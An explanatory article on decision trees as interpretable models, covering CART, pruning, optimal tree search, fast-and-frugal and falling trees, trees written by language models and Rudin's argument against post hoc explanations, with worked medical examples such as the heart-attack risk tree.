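# Decision trees as interpretable models in medicine and other high-stakes settings

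## What is a decision tree, and what does it mean to call one interpretable?

A decision tree is a model that predicts something about a case through a series of questions. Each answer determines the next question, until the series ends in a prediction. Computer programs build these trees from records of past cases, for instance to predict whether a patient will survive or a borrower will default. Decision trees are attractive in medicine, courts, credit and public services because a person can in principle follow every step. Researchers therefore treat them as a standard example of an interpretable model, meaning one that a person can follow without a second model to explain it. The opposite is a black-box model, such as a large neural network, which involves too much calculation for anyone to follow.

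A much-repeated example comes from *Classification and Regression Trees*, the 1984 book in which Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone set out one of the main methods for learning trees from data. The American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree* describes where the data came from. In the late 1970s researchers at the medical center of the University of California, San Diego followed 215 patients after a heart attack. They recorded 19 variables for each patient, such as age and blood pressure, and noted who survived more than 30 days. The tree that Breiman and his co-authors built from these records uses only three of the 19. Two psychologists, Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, lay out its branches:

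1. Did the patient's systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading) stay above 91 throughout the first 24 hours? If not, the patient is at high risk.
2. If it did, is the patient older than 62.5? If not, the patient is at low risk.
3. If so, does the patient have sinus tachycardia, a heartbeat that is regular but abnormally fast? If so, the risk is high; if not, it is low.

Two invented patients show how the tree works. A man of 55 has a blood pressure that falls to 84 during his first night in hospital. The tree classifies him as high risk after one question, without using his age or heart rhythm. A woman of 70 has a lowest reading of 118 and a normal pulse. Her blood pressure leads to the question about age, her age leads to the question about rhythm, and she is classified as low risk because her pulse is normal.

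Each question in a tree is called a split, and each end point is called a leaf. The depth of a tree is the largest number of questions on any route through it. The heart-attack tree has three splits, four leaves and a depth of three, although the 55-year-old man reached a leaf after one question.

A leaf also has a probability, which is the share of its training cases (the past records used to build the tree) that had the outcome. Suppose 40 of the 215 patients had landed in one leaf and 12 of them had died, giving a leaf probability of 30%. Whether that leaf is labeled "high risk" or "low risk" also depends on which mistake is worse. According to the American Mathematical Society, Breiman and his co-authors gave a penalty of 8 for missing a patient who would die and 3 for raising a false alarm over a survivor. If p is the leaf probability, the average penalty per patient is 8p for the label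 "low risk" and 3(1 − p) for "high risk". "High risk" has the lower penalty once p passes 3/11, or about 27%, so this leaf would be labeled "high risk" even though 70% of its patients survived. A doctor who took the label to mean "will probably die" would be wrong, and could not discover the mistake from the tree's three questions.

The American Mathematical Society column calls the tree more accurate than any other known test, while Todd and Gigerenzer claim only that it beat some rather complex statistical methods. The narrower claim is safer for a tree learned from 215 patients at one center. The tree can also be slow to use. Todd and Gigerenzer introduce it with a man rushed to hospital and a doctor who must decide quickly, but its first question concerns the lowest blood pressure over 24 hours. The doctor can answer at once only if an early reading is already low enough, and otherwise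 the answer takes a day.

### Learned trees, expert flowcharts and forests

Decision trees have more than one name because researchers invented them twice, according to a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare. Statisticians, led by Breiman's group, called them classification trees. Ross Quinlan and others in machine learning called them decision trees, which is now the name used for both.

A flowchart on a hospital ward can look exactly like a learned tree, but experts write the flowchart from trials, experience and agreement among themselves. A program builds the learned tree by searching the data for the questions, cut-offs and order that best separate the outcomes. The cut at 62.5 years is a sign of a learned tree, since a committee would more likely have chosen 60 or 65. A skeptic should check the evidence behind each step of a flowchart. A learned tree can pick up any regularity in its data,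 including accidents of one hospital in one period, so the essential check is its performance on new patients.

Many trees are built partly from expert knowledge and partly from data. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, recalled a project for the US Environmental Protection Agency to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra, which record the weights of the fragments when a compound breaks apart. His team studied the known signs of chlorine and wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions based on them. A program then used the records of 25,000 compounds to choose which of those questions to include in the tree and in what order.

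A forest consists of hundreds of decision trees, each grown on a different random draw from the same records, and its prediction is their average or majority vote. Anyone can follow one of those trees, but to follow a forest of 500 trees with ten questions each, a person would have to answer 5,000 questions about a single patient and then combine 500 results. A forest is therefore a black-box model, even though it is made of trees. The term "tree-based model" covers both trees and forests, so knowing that a model is tree-based is little help in judging whether a person can follow it.

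### Four things "interpretable" can mean

The word "interpretable" has no agreed definition. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton complained that researchers declared their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He separated three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can contemplate the whole of it at once and work through it. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand how its learning procedure behaves and what it will converge to. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the term ill-defined and sorts models by the same three properties.

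Studies of people who use trees test abilities that don't match Lipton's categories one to one: working out the model's output for a given case by hand, seeing the whole model, knowing what change in a case would alter the prediction, and understanding why the pattern holds in the world. Someone can have one of these abilities without the others.

A person can easily work out a decision tree's output by hand, because each case follows a single route. Understanding the whole tree is much harder. Lipton observed that the number of nodes may grow much faster than the length of a route, and for that reason suggested two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the computation needed for a single output. A binary tree of depth three has at most seven splits and eight leaves. One of depth ten can have 1,023 splits and 1,024 leaves, though no patient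 needs more than ten answers. A nurse could run a case through the larger tree in a minute or two and still not know how it treats patients in general, or whether it handles some group strangely. The route may be enough for a bedside decision, but an auditor needs to understand the whole tree.

This is why the experiments in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limit the depth of their trees. Lipton went further and concluded that no family of models is inherently interpretable, since a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. His argument is persuasive for whole models but less so for single predictions, because a person can still read the short chain of conditions behind each prediction, even in a deep tree.

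Even a small tree can be misread. TIBCO's *Characteristics of Classification Trees*, a page in a software manual, condenses the heart-attack tree into one sentence: a patient will not survive 30 days if, and only if, the blood pressure is above 91, the age is above 62.5 and sinus tachycardia is present. This omits one of the tree's two high-risk leaves, so the man of 55 whose pressure fell to 84 would be classified as low risk. Anyone who knows that very low blood pressure after a heart attack is dangerous can spot this error, but most people could not spot an error in a neural network.

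The questions also have to mean something to the reader, a property Lipton calls decomposability. His example of a meaningful question is whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure (the lower number) is over 150. A tree isn't decomposable if its inputs are anonymous or heavily processed. A model can be simulatable without being decomposable, although *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, treats any simulatable model as decomposable too. For example, a tree with two questions about a risk score from another program fits on a card and anyone can run it, but readers can't tell from the card what the score stands for.

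Knowing what change would alter a prediction matters most to the person the prediction is about. The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of a rejected loan applicant, who may want the reasons in order to reapply more successfully or contest a false premise. The heart-attack tree makes such changes easy to find. The woman of 70 would move to high risk if her heart began to race or her pressure dropped far enough, but a change of age alone would not affect her label. For some patients, the label changes between ages 62 and 63, but it never changes between 63 and 90 if the other readings stay the same. In a tree of depth ten, though, a changed answer near the top sends the case into another branch with up to nine further questions, and the reader has to trace a new route for each change. Knowing how a prediction would change is also a separate ability from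 working out the prediction itself. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), which concerns mathematical formulas and not trees, measured the two with different survey questions, some about a formula's output and others about its behavior as one variable moved within an interval.

A tree therefore offers these three abilities only while it is small, and even a small tree doesn't explain why its pattern holds. Lipton retells a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, in which a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. The pattern in the data was real, and it probably arose because doctors treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma might have lost the treatment that kept them alive. A tree could contain the same pattern as a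 split on asthma, and everyone could follow it. Being able to see the split is a real advantage, because a doctor might well object to it, but the objection would be based on the doctor's own knowledge of medicine.

Breiman, criticizing conventional regression, wrote that the conclusions drawn from a statistical model are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". This applies equally to his own trees. The American Mathematical Society column overlooks this when it infers from the three questions that those factors are important in determining a patient's chance of surviving. The data show only that the three were useful for prediction. A variable can drop out of a tree because another carries much the same information, and a variable that stays may only be correlated with the real cause. Marshall (2001), in *The use of classification and regression trees in clinical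 epidemiology*, argued that tree methods have serious limitations even though they seem close to clinical reasoning. One is that a tree gives no estimate of a factor's effect with the other factors held equal. The heart-attack tree uses age only for patients whose pressure stayed above 91, so a reader cannot tell from it how much age matters for everyone else.

### How to tell whether a tree predicts well

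A person can follow a decision tree perfectly and still get a bad prediction, so its accuracy must be measured separately. For example, if 100 of 1,000 heart-attack patients die within 30 days, a tree might label 80 of those 100 as high risk, along with 180 of the 900 survivors.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model labels high risk, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it labels low risk, here 720 of 900, also 80%. Both are needed because overall accuracy can mislead when the outcome is rare. A rule that labeled everyone low risk would be right about 900 of these 1,000 patients, compared with the tree's 800, but would miss every death. Even with 80% sensitivity and specificity, the tree gives many false alarms, since only 80 of the 260 patients it labels high risk die. Breiman's chlorine tree did much better, correctly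 classifying 95% of compounds with chlorine and 95% of those without it.

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the cutoff between high and low risk. A lower cutoff catches more deaths but raises more false alarms. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarizes performance across all possible cutoffs. It equals the chance that the model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two patients died, with predicted risks of 60% and 30%, and three survived, with predicted risks of 40%, 20% and 10%, there are six pairs of one death and one survivor. The model gives the patient who died the higher risk in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half, and small trees produce many ties because everyone in a leaf gets the same probability. A tree with four leaves can give at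 most four different risks.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. Alkan, Sivangi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a model that predicts a 15% risk of death within 30 days. If the model is well calibrated, about 15 in every 100 patients with that prediction will die. A model can have a high AUC and poor calibration. Halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model would leave the ranking of patients, and so the AUC, unchanged, but a patient with a true risk of 15% would get a prediction of 7.5%. For a precise check of calibration, Alkan and colleagues recommend at least 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without. The San Diego heart-attack study was too small to meet this recommendation, with 215 patients in total.

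All these figures are too optimistic if they are calculated on the data used to build the model. External validation means testing a finished model on people from another place or time. Alkan and colleagues describe a tool that uses regression, not a tree, to predict which patients with a first episode of psychosis will still have symptoms later. Its AUC fell only slightly, from 0.74 in a check within the original group of patients to 0.73 among patients from other sites. The researchers add that relatively few studies report both kinds of check.

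## How is a small, accurate tree learned from data?

A program that learns a decision tree has to choose which questions to ask, in what order, and where to put each cut-off. Most programs learn greedily, picking the split that looks best at each step and fixing it before moving on. The standard example is CART, which Breiman and colleagues described in a 1984 book, and researchers still compare newer methods with it.

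### Greedy learning, one split at a time

CART starts with all the training cases in a single group. It tries every available question, scores the two subgroups that each would produce, and keeps the question with the best score. It then does the same with each subgroup, and never revises an earlier choice.

A variable such as age allows infinitely many cut-offs, but all cut-offs between two neighboring values in the data divide the training cases in the same way, as Fidone, Cascione and Guidotti (2026) explain in *Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders*. The program therefore needs to try only one cut-off between each pair of neighbors. Traditional programs use the midpoint, which is probably why the heart-attack tree splits age at 62.5. With 215 patients and 19 variables, the first split has at most 19 × 214 = 4,066 candidates, and a computer can score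 them all almost instantly.

The usual score is Gini impurity, which measures how mixed a group is. If p is the share of the group with the outcome, the impurity is 2p(1 − p). This is the chance that two random draws from the group, with the first case put back before the second draw, have different outcomes. It is 0 when everyone has the same outcome and peaks at 0.5 when the group is evenly divided.

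If 20 of 100 patients died, their impurity is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Asking whether a patient has low blood pressure splits them into 30 who do, with 15 deaths, and 70 who don't, with 5 deaths. The impurity is 0.5 for the 30 and about 0.133 for the 70. Weighting each figure by the group's share of the patients gives 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.133, or about 0.243. The question lowers the impurity by about 0.077, and CART compares that drop with the drop from every other candidate question.

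Counting the patients whom the tree labels wrongly would be a simpler score, but it can miss useful splits. Suppose a question divides 100 patients, 20 of whom died, into a group of 70 with 5 deaths and a group of 30 with 15. Before the split, labeling everyone "low risk" is wrong for 20 patients. After it, "low risk" is wrong for 5 of the 70, and either label is wrong for 15 of the 30. The total is still 20, so a program that counted errors would not favor the split, even though it separates patients with a 50% risk from patients with a 7% risk. The split may reduce errors only when another follows it. If a question about heart rate then divided the 30 into 14 patients with 12 deaths and 16 with 3, the total would fall to 2 + 3 + 5 = 10.

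Counting errors also treats every error as equally bad. Suppose instead that a missed death carries a penalty of 5 and a false alarm a penalty of 1. Before the split, labeling all 100 patients "low risk" gives a total penalty of 20 × 5 = 100, and labeling them all "high risk" gives 80 × 1 = 80, so "high risk" is the better label. After the split, the 30 patients with low blood pressure get the label "high risk", which produces 15 false alarms and a penalty of 15. The other 70 get "low risk", which misses 5 deaths and adds a penalty of 5 × 5 = 25. The split lowers the total penalty from 80 to 40.

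The relative harm of different mistakes can influence the questions as well as the labels. If the program counts each death as five patients while it grows the tree, the 100 patients become 180, and a different question may rank first. The designers then have to recalculate the leaf probabilities from the real counts. Otherwise the 15 deaths among 30 patients would be counted as 75 among 90, and a 50% risk would be reported as 83%. The 5-to-1 ratio is a judgment about how bad each mistake is and cannot be learned from the training data.

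### Stopping and pruning

Without a limit, CART keeps splitting until every leaf contains only deaths or only survivors, or until no question can divide a leaf further. Such a tree can classify every training case correctly but predict poorly on new ones, because its last splits fit chance patterns in the training data. A leaf with two patients who both happened to die would predict certain death for anyone who reached it. The simplest protection is a stopping rule, such as a maximum depth or a minimum number of cases in each leaf.

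Some programs also stop when no question improves the score by much, which is riskier because a weak question can make a strong one possible further down the tree. Breiman and his co-authors therefore let the tree grow too large and then pruned it from the bottom up. Pruning adds a penalty for each leaf to the share of training cases that the tree labels wrongly, and keeps the version with the lowest total. For example, a tree with 12 leaves might mislabel 8% of its training cases, and a pruned version with 5 leaves might mislabel 11%. At a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, the large tree's total is 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.20 and the small one's is 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.16, so pruning keeps the small tree. At a penalty of 0.002, the totals are 0.104 and 0.120, so it keeps the large one.

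Choosing the penalty by the errors on the training cases would always favor no penalty, because the largest tree fits those cases best. Instead, the program usually chooses it by cross-validation. It sets aside a tenth of the cases, grows a tree on the rest, prunes it with each candidate penalty, and counts the errors on the tenth it set aside. It repeats this for each of the other nine tenths and chooses the penalty with the fewest errors on average.

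### When the best next question is the wrong one

Pruning can only remove questions that greedy learning has already found, and greedy learning can miss a good tree. Suppose a drug protects people who carry a certain gene variant and harms people who don't. One test shows whether a patient carries the variant, and another shows whether the drug is in the patient's blood. Among 100 patients, 25 have each of the four combinations of results. The 25 carriers without the drug fall ill, and so do the 25 non-carriers with it.

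Half of the carriers fall ill, as do half of the non-carriers, so the gene test alone leaves the impurity at exactly 0.5, and the same is true of the drug test. Together the two tests classify all 100 patients correctly, in a tree with three splits and four leaves. But greedy learning scores one question at a time, so any variable with a slight accidental link to the illness will score better than either test. If 28 of the 50 older patients fell ill, against 22 of the 50 younger ones, splitting on age would lower the impurity to about 0.493, and CART would make that split first. With a depth limit of two, each path could then include only one of the tests. Unless age happened to be linked to the tests in some other way, the tree would label only 56 of the 100 patients correctly.

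Breiman later gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that the B applies to CART, not to decision trees as a class. CART doesn't optimize any overall measure of the finished tree, so it may miss a small, accurate tree even when one exists. The logic is correct, but its practical importance depends on how much better the best tree is than CART's greedy one, and measuring that difference requires a program that can find the best tree.

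### Searching for the best whole tree

An optimal tree has the best score on the training data among all trees of a permitted size. Many programs use the same kind of score that guides pruning:

score = (training errors ÷ number of cases) + λ × (number of leaves)

Here λ is the penalty per leaf. With 1,000 patients and a λ of 0.005, an extra leaf must reduce the number of misclassified patients by more than five to be worth adding. Other programs set a fixed limit on depth or leaves and minimize the errors within it. In both approaches the program compares whole trees instead of settling one split at a time.

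Finding the best small tree is hard because there are so many possible trees. *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees* (Xu, Ghosh and Tan, 2026) shows that with n cases and d variables, trees of at most L leaves can divide the cases in no more than (dn)^L ways. For the heart-attack data, with 215 patients, 19 variables and four leaves, that limit is about 280 trillion. Greedy learning scores at most about 12,000 candidate questions to build a tree of depth three from these data. Finding the optimal tree is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every dataset.

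Dimitris Bertsimas and Jack Dunn made the search practical for small trees in 2017 with OCT, short for optimal classification trees. As Hong and Chen (2026) explain in *Optimal Pattern Detection Tree for Symbolic Rule-Based Classification*, OCT represents the tree as a list of decisions: which variable each split uses, which leaf each patient reaches, and whether that leaf's label is wrong for the patient. Constraints ensure that each patient reaches exactly one leaf, and only by giving the answers that lead to it. A general-purpose optimization program, called a solver, then looks for the set of decisions with the best score. Hong and Chen say this approach is feasible because solving power has grown 800 billion-fold over recent decades.

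Even so, the problem soon becomes too large. According to *BooleanOCT* (2024), the number of yes-or-no decisions grows roughly in proportion to the number of cases times 2 to the power of the tree's depth. For 10,000 patients, that is about 40,000 decisions at depth two and 160,000 at depth four.

According to the same paper, Bertsimas and Dunn found that OCT was on average 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than CART on new cases. A version in which one question can combine several variables gained 3 to 5 points, but a question about a weighted sum of age, pulse and blood pressure is much harder to read. At depth four, random forests were still about 5 points more accurate than OCT and 3 points more accurate than the version with combined questions. Traps like the gene-and-drug example are therefore real, but they do not seem to make greedy learning much less accurate on typical data.

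### How programs discard trees without building them

Many newer programs, including GOSDT (2020) and STreeD (2023), use dynamic programming, which breaks a problem into smaller ones and reuses their answers. It works because, once a question has divided the patients, the best tree for one subgroup does not depend on the tree for the other. Tu and Fan (2026), in *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, write the search as a rule that applies to every group in turn. The best result for a group is either a single leaf or the question whose two subgroups have the lowest combined total, with each subgroup already solved in the same way. This rule finds the right tree in the gene-and-drug example because the program rates the gene test by the best trees beneath it, which use the drug test and make no errors.

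The program also stores the result for every group of patients it solves. Asking about low blood pressure and then about age produces the same group as asking in the opposite order, so the program has to solve that group only once. Five answers can come in 120 different orders, all leading to the same group.

Bounds let the program discard trees it has never built. Suppose the best tree so far for 1,000 patients scores 0.150. The program tries a first question about sex and finds that the best possible subtree for the women alone adds 0.155 to the score. The total cannot fall below 0.155 whatever the subtree for the men, so the program can discard every tree that begins with that question.

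The leaf penalty rules out other trees. At a λ of 0.005, a leaf that mislabels four of the 1,000 patients is not worth splitting, because the penalty for a new leaf equals that for five errors and the split could remove at most four. Some programs also use the fact that some errors are unavoidable. If three patients have identical records and only one of them died, every tree must mislabel at least one of them.

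This can save a lot of time. In *Mixed integer linear optimization formulations for learning optimal binary classification trees* (2022), five versions of the solver approach took between 14 and 40 minutes to find the best tree of depth two for FICO's credit data, and a sixth ran out of time. A version of GOSDT took less than half a second. It used a black-box model to guess promising cut-offs in advance, and a wrong guess can exclude the best tree.

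### What the newest programs can solve

Tu and Fan describe three methods from 2025. SPLIT searches the upper part of the tree exactly and fills in the lower levels greedily. ConTree works directly with measurements such as age, whereas most programs first convert them into a fixed set of yes-or-no questions. Branches uses a search strategy from automated planning.

Tu and Fan's own program, Adaptive STreeD, reduces the number of both questions and patient records. A random forest first picks the 20 most promising yes-or-no questions. Next, the program merges patients with the same outcome and identical answers to those 20 questions into one weighted record, and solves the smaller problem exactly. It then keeps the questions in the best tree so far, uses CART to propose replacements for the others, and starts again.

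They tested it on five public datasets, from 10,459 FICO credit records to 786,363 Capital One transactions, each with 230 to 758 yes-or-no questions. All runs took place on one desktop computer with a limit of 600 seconds. The table shows the median times.

| Maximum depth | STreeD with every question | Adaptive STreeD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 98 seconds | 13 seconds |
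| 4 | 607 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 5 | no tree within the limits | 42 seconds |
| 6 | no tree within the limits | 95 seconds |
| 7 | no tree within the limits | 224 seconds |

The reduced search lost very little training accuracy, coming within 0.1 percentage points of the full search in 60 of 75 comparisons at depths two to four. It can prove that a tree is the best one for its 20 questions, but a different 20 might have given a better tree. Even the full search finds the best tree only for the questions it is given, and someone has to decide how finely to divide age or blood pressure before the search begins.

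Average training accuracy rose from 80.1% at depth four to 81.0% at depth seven, but accuracy on new cases peaked at depth three, four or five, depending on the dataset. Even a thorough search can fit chance patterns in the training data, and the risk depends on the number of leaves and cases. For trees that predict a number, such as days in hospital, Xu and colleagues prove that the extra error from having to learn the tree from data is at most roughly proportional to L × log(nd) ÷ n, where L is the number of leaves, n the number of cases and d the number of variables. With 8 leaves and 20 variables, that quantity is about 70 times smaller for 100,000 cases than for 1,000, so an optimal tree learned from a few hundred patients has much weaker support than one learned from 100,000.

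Fidone and colleagues instead collect many trees for one dataset and train a neural network to represent each tree as a point in a continuous space. They then search that space for points where a second model predicts high accuracy and few splits, and convert the best points back into trees. The results matched the accuracy of established near-optimal methods with smaller trees. Although a neural network helps find the tree, the result is an ordinary tree that anyone can read.

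### Trees designed around the person who uses them

A score based only on errors and leaves ignores how long an answer takes to obtain, so a program can put a slow question first, as in the heart-attack tree. Hong and Chen let experts restrict which variables may appear at each position in the tree. They give the example of putting blood tests near the top and symptoms further down, to match the order of a clinical work-up. An emergency department could use the same method to make the first question one that a nurse can answer when the patient arrives.

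Their program also searches for a single good rule instead of a whole tree. A rule's score is the number of cases it covers minus a weight times the number it mislabels. With a weight of 5, a rule that covers 40 patients and mislabels 4 scores 20, so the program prefers a rule that covers 25 and mislabels none, which scores 25.

Fast-and-frugal trees come from psychology. Each question in these trees has at least one answer that leads directly to a decision, and the last question has two such answers. Katsikopoulos, Pereira and Keller (2026), in *Fast-and-frugal decision trees for clinicians*, argue that doctors are often right to resist standard decision models, which can be opaque and demand overwhelming calculations. They recommend models that use a few obtainable pieces of information, say no more than five, and describe applications in fetal monitoring and assignment to intensive care.

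A designer can build such a tree with little more than a table of past cases. The designer first chooses a cut-off for each candidate sign, then ranks the signs, for instance by the average of their sensitivity and specificity, and keeps the best few. What remains is to decide which answer to each question ends the process. The heart-attack tree is itself fast-and-frugal, and its three questions in the same order allow four different trees. Each of them gives the label "high risk" to a different set of patients:

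- patients with any one of the three signs (low blood pressure, age over 62.5, sinus tachycardia);
- patients with low blood pressure, and patients with both of the other signs, as in the published tree;
- patients with low blood pressure and at least one of the other signs;
- patients with all three signs.

Each tree in this list labels fewer patients "high risk" than the one before, so it raises fewer false alarms and misses more deaths. A hospital that considers a missed death far worse than a false alarm would choose a tree from the top of the list. Choosing the exits takes the place of assigning weights to the two kinds of error, and the staff can see the effect without any calculation.

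Falling trees put the riskiest patients first. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) requires that where one answer ends in a leaf and the other leads to more questions, the leaf carry a risk at least as high as any leaf reached through those questions. A doctor who reaches an early leaf therefore knows that no patient who goes on to the later questions is at greater risk. The heart-attack tree breaks this rule at its second question, where patients of 62.5 or younger are labelled "low risk" while older patients go on to a question that can end in "high risk".

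Their program, GRAVITree, searches with dynamic programming and bounds, and the falling rule provides an extra bound. If a question would create a subgroup with a higher average risk than the last leaf above it, some leaf inside that subgroup must also have a higher risk, so the program can reject the question immediately. GRAVITree also penalizes every question whose two answers both lead to further questions. A heavy penalty produces a single chain of questions, while a light one allows a fuller tree. The program returns every falling tree that scores almost as well as the best (a Rashomon set), so experts can choose among them.

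Babbar and colleagues compared falling trees with ordinary small trees from a program called TreeFARMS. On 16 of the 22 datasets, cases with the outcome needed fewer questions on average in the falling trees, but these trees usually had a slightly higher error rate. Three of the six exceptions were datasets on criminal reoffending (NIJ and COMPAS) and credit (FICO), so the advantage was missing in some of the settings where people most want readable models.

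Their medical example is predicting death in intensive care. The best falling trees classified between 66% and 71% of test patients correctly. XGBoost, a program that combines many trees, classified 73% correctly with the same yes-or-no questions and 78% with the original measurements, so converting the measurements into yes-or-no questions lowered its accuracy by 5 points.

The researchers had also discarded most of the survivors to get equal numbers of deaths and survivors, although only about 10% of the original patients died. This doesn't change how the leaves rank by risk, but it inflates the risk shown for each one. A leaf with an 80% risk in the balanced data would correspond to about 32% among the original patients, which is the figure a doctor would need.

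### Trees written by language models

All of these methods need records of past cases, and a hospital may have only a few dozen for a rare condition. Language models learn from large amounts of text, including a lot about medicine, so researchers have tried using them to write trees from little or no data.

Knauer, Brisson and colleagues (2024), in *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree*, gave four language models the variable names, the outcome to predict, a depth limit of two and one example tree, but no patient records. They compared the resulting trees with optimal trees learned from two thirds of each dataset. There were 15 datasets, and the 13 public ones had at most 500 records each. On average, the language models' trees scored 0.15 to 0.22 lower than the optimal trees on F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct and has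 a maximum of 1.

The language models' trees did better on 27% of the datasets, including both of the private medical ones. For recovery after a knee ligament injury, a tree by GPT-4o scored 0.66 and the optimal tree 0.49. For recovery after other injuries, the best language model's tree scored 0.62 and the optimal tree 0.45. These two results are the most informative because the private datasets cannot have been in the models' training data, whereas at least one model showed signs of having partly memorized 62% of the public datasets. But the optimal trees were a weak baseline here because there were so few patients to learn from. The models also date from 2024, and current ones may do better.

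*Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models* (Carrasco, Urrutia and Abeliuk, 2025) follows the steps of CART but replaces the training data with a language model. The model proposes cut-offs and estimates the probabilities, and the program calculates the Gini impurity from those estimates. The whole tree therefore depends on numbers that have not been checked against patient records.

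*From Prompts to Trees* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a language model only the names and types of the variables. The model writes single rules, such as "age is at least 20", and rates its confidence in each from 1 to 10. An ordinary program then builds the tree. At each split, it considers the rules with the highest confidence and picks the one that gives the lowest Gini impurity on a handful of labeled cases. Finally, the language model reviews each path from root to leaf, and the program changes the leaf's label if the model is more than 70% confident in a different one.

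With only two labeled cases per class, this method averaged 75% accuracy across eight datasets, compared with 64% for CART, 63% for the method of Knauer and colleagues, and 56% for that of Carrasco and colleagues. The advantage shrinks with more data. With 48 labeled cases from a dataset on nursery-school applications, logistic regression was slightly more accurate, at 85.5% against 84.0%. Building a tree with this method took 16 to 20 seconds on the three datasets that Qiu and colleagues timed.

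The final review raised accuracy by 8% on diabetes data and 2% on spam data, but it makes the tree harder to check. In an ordinary tree, the label on a leaf comes from counting cases, and anyone with the data can repeat the count. Here the label may come from the language model and contradict the few cases that reached the leaf, and a reader of the tree cannot tell which leaves are affected. Qiu and colleagues warn that their trees inherit any biases of the language model and urge caution in high-stakes uses.

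## Why use a tree instead of explaining a black-box model afterwards?

A hospital that wants its doctors to understand a model's predictions can use a tree, or it can keep a black-box model and add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the prediction. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, gives the example of a model that predicts kidney failure in an intensive care patient. The explanation might attribute 25% of the prediction to advanced age, 20% to high blood pressure and 15% to a high level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Whether this list is a good substitute for a tree depends on how far the doctor can rely on it.

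### Rudin's case against explanations

The best-known argument for using a simple model from the start comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, that a post hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it always matched the black-box model, it could replace that model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the person reading it usually cannot tell whether it is wrong in a given case.

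This argument works best against explanations that stand in for the whole model. Some explanations make a narrower claim, such as "with a creatinine level below 1.5, the prediction would have been low risk". This kind of claim can be exactly true, and anyone with access to the model can check it by rerunning the model with the changed value. But it covers only one change for one patient, and Rudin also criticizes explanations for being incomplete.

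An explanation can also match a model's predictions and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of the COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it. A rule such as "high risk because the person is black" could reproduce many of the scores without describing how COMPAS calculates them. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

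Rudin also discusses mistakes in the data. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and staff enter them by hand. If they mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error in 130 is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. For a tree with three questions, it is about 3%. In slides for a 2021 talk, Rudin cites Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. With a small tree, a prisoner or a lawyer could check three answers against the file in a minute. However, a single error can do more damage in a tree. A wrong answer to the first question sends the case down the wrong branch, whereas one wrong entry among 130 may barely change a score.

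A simple model also makes it easier to account for facts the model leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to factor that in themselves. Many judges may not know this. With a tree, a judge could see that none of the questions concerns the current crime and adjust the decision without counting anything twice. The judge would still have to decide how large the adjustment should be.

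Rudin argues that a hospital or court that explains a black box has to check two models, the black box and its explanation, instead of one. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, predicts that this rule would rarely, if ever, allow a black box in such decisions. That prediction relies on Rudin's claim that simple models are usually about as accurate as complex ones on data with meaningful variables.

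### Practical reasons in medicine

Apart from the argument about explanations, trees have practical advantages on a hospital ward. Doctors already use flowcharts, so the format is familiar. A tree of depth three needs at most three facts about a patient, which can save blood tests and waiting time. A nurse can follow the tree on a printed card, even in a clinic without a computer.

The units matter too. In *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF*, Santana, Katayama and colleagues (2026) built trees to guide drug treatment for heart failure and deliberately kept each variable in the units doctors use. One split is at a blood urea nitrogen level of 37.5 mg/dL, which a doctor can compare directly with an ordinary laboratory report. The model behind the trees uses standardized values, which a doctor would have to calculate.

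A clinic must still be able to answer every question in a tree, even if one patient's route uses only three. Where an electronic record already holds hundreds of values for every patient, a model with 400 inputs takes no extra staff time, so the case for a tree has to rest on its readability.

### The case for testing over explaining

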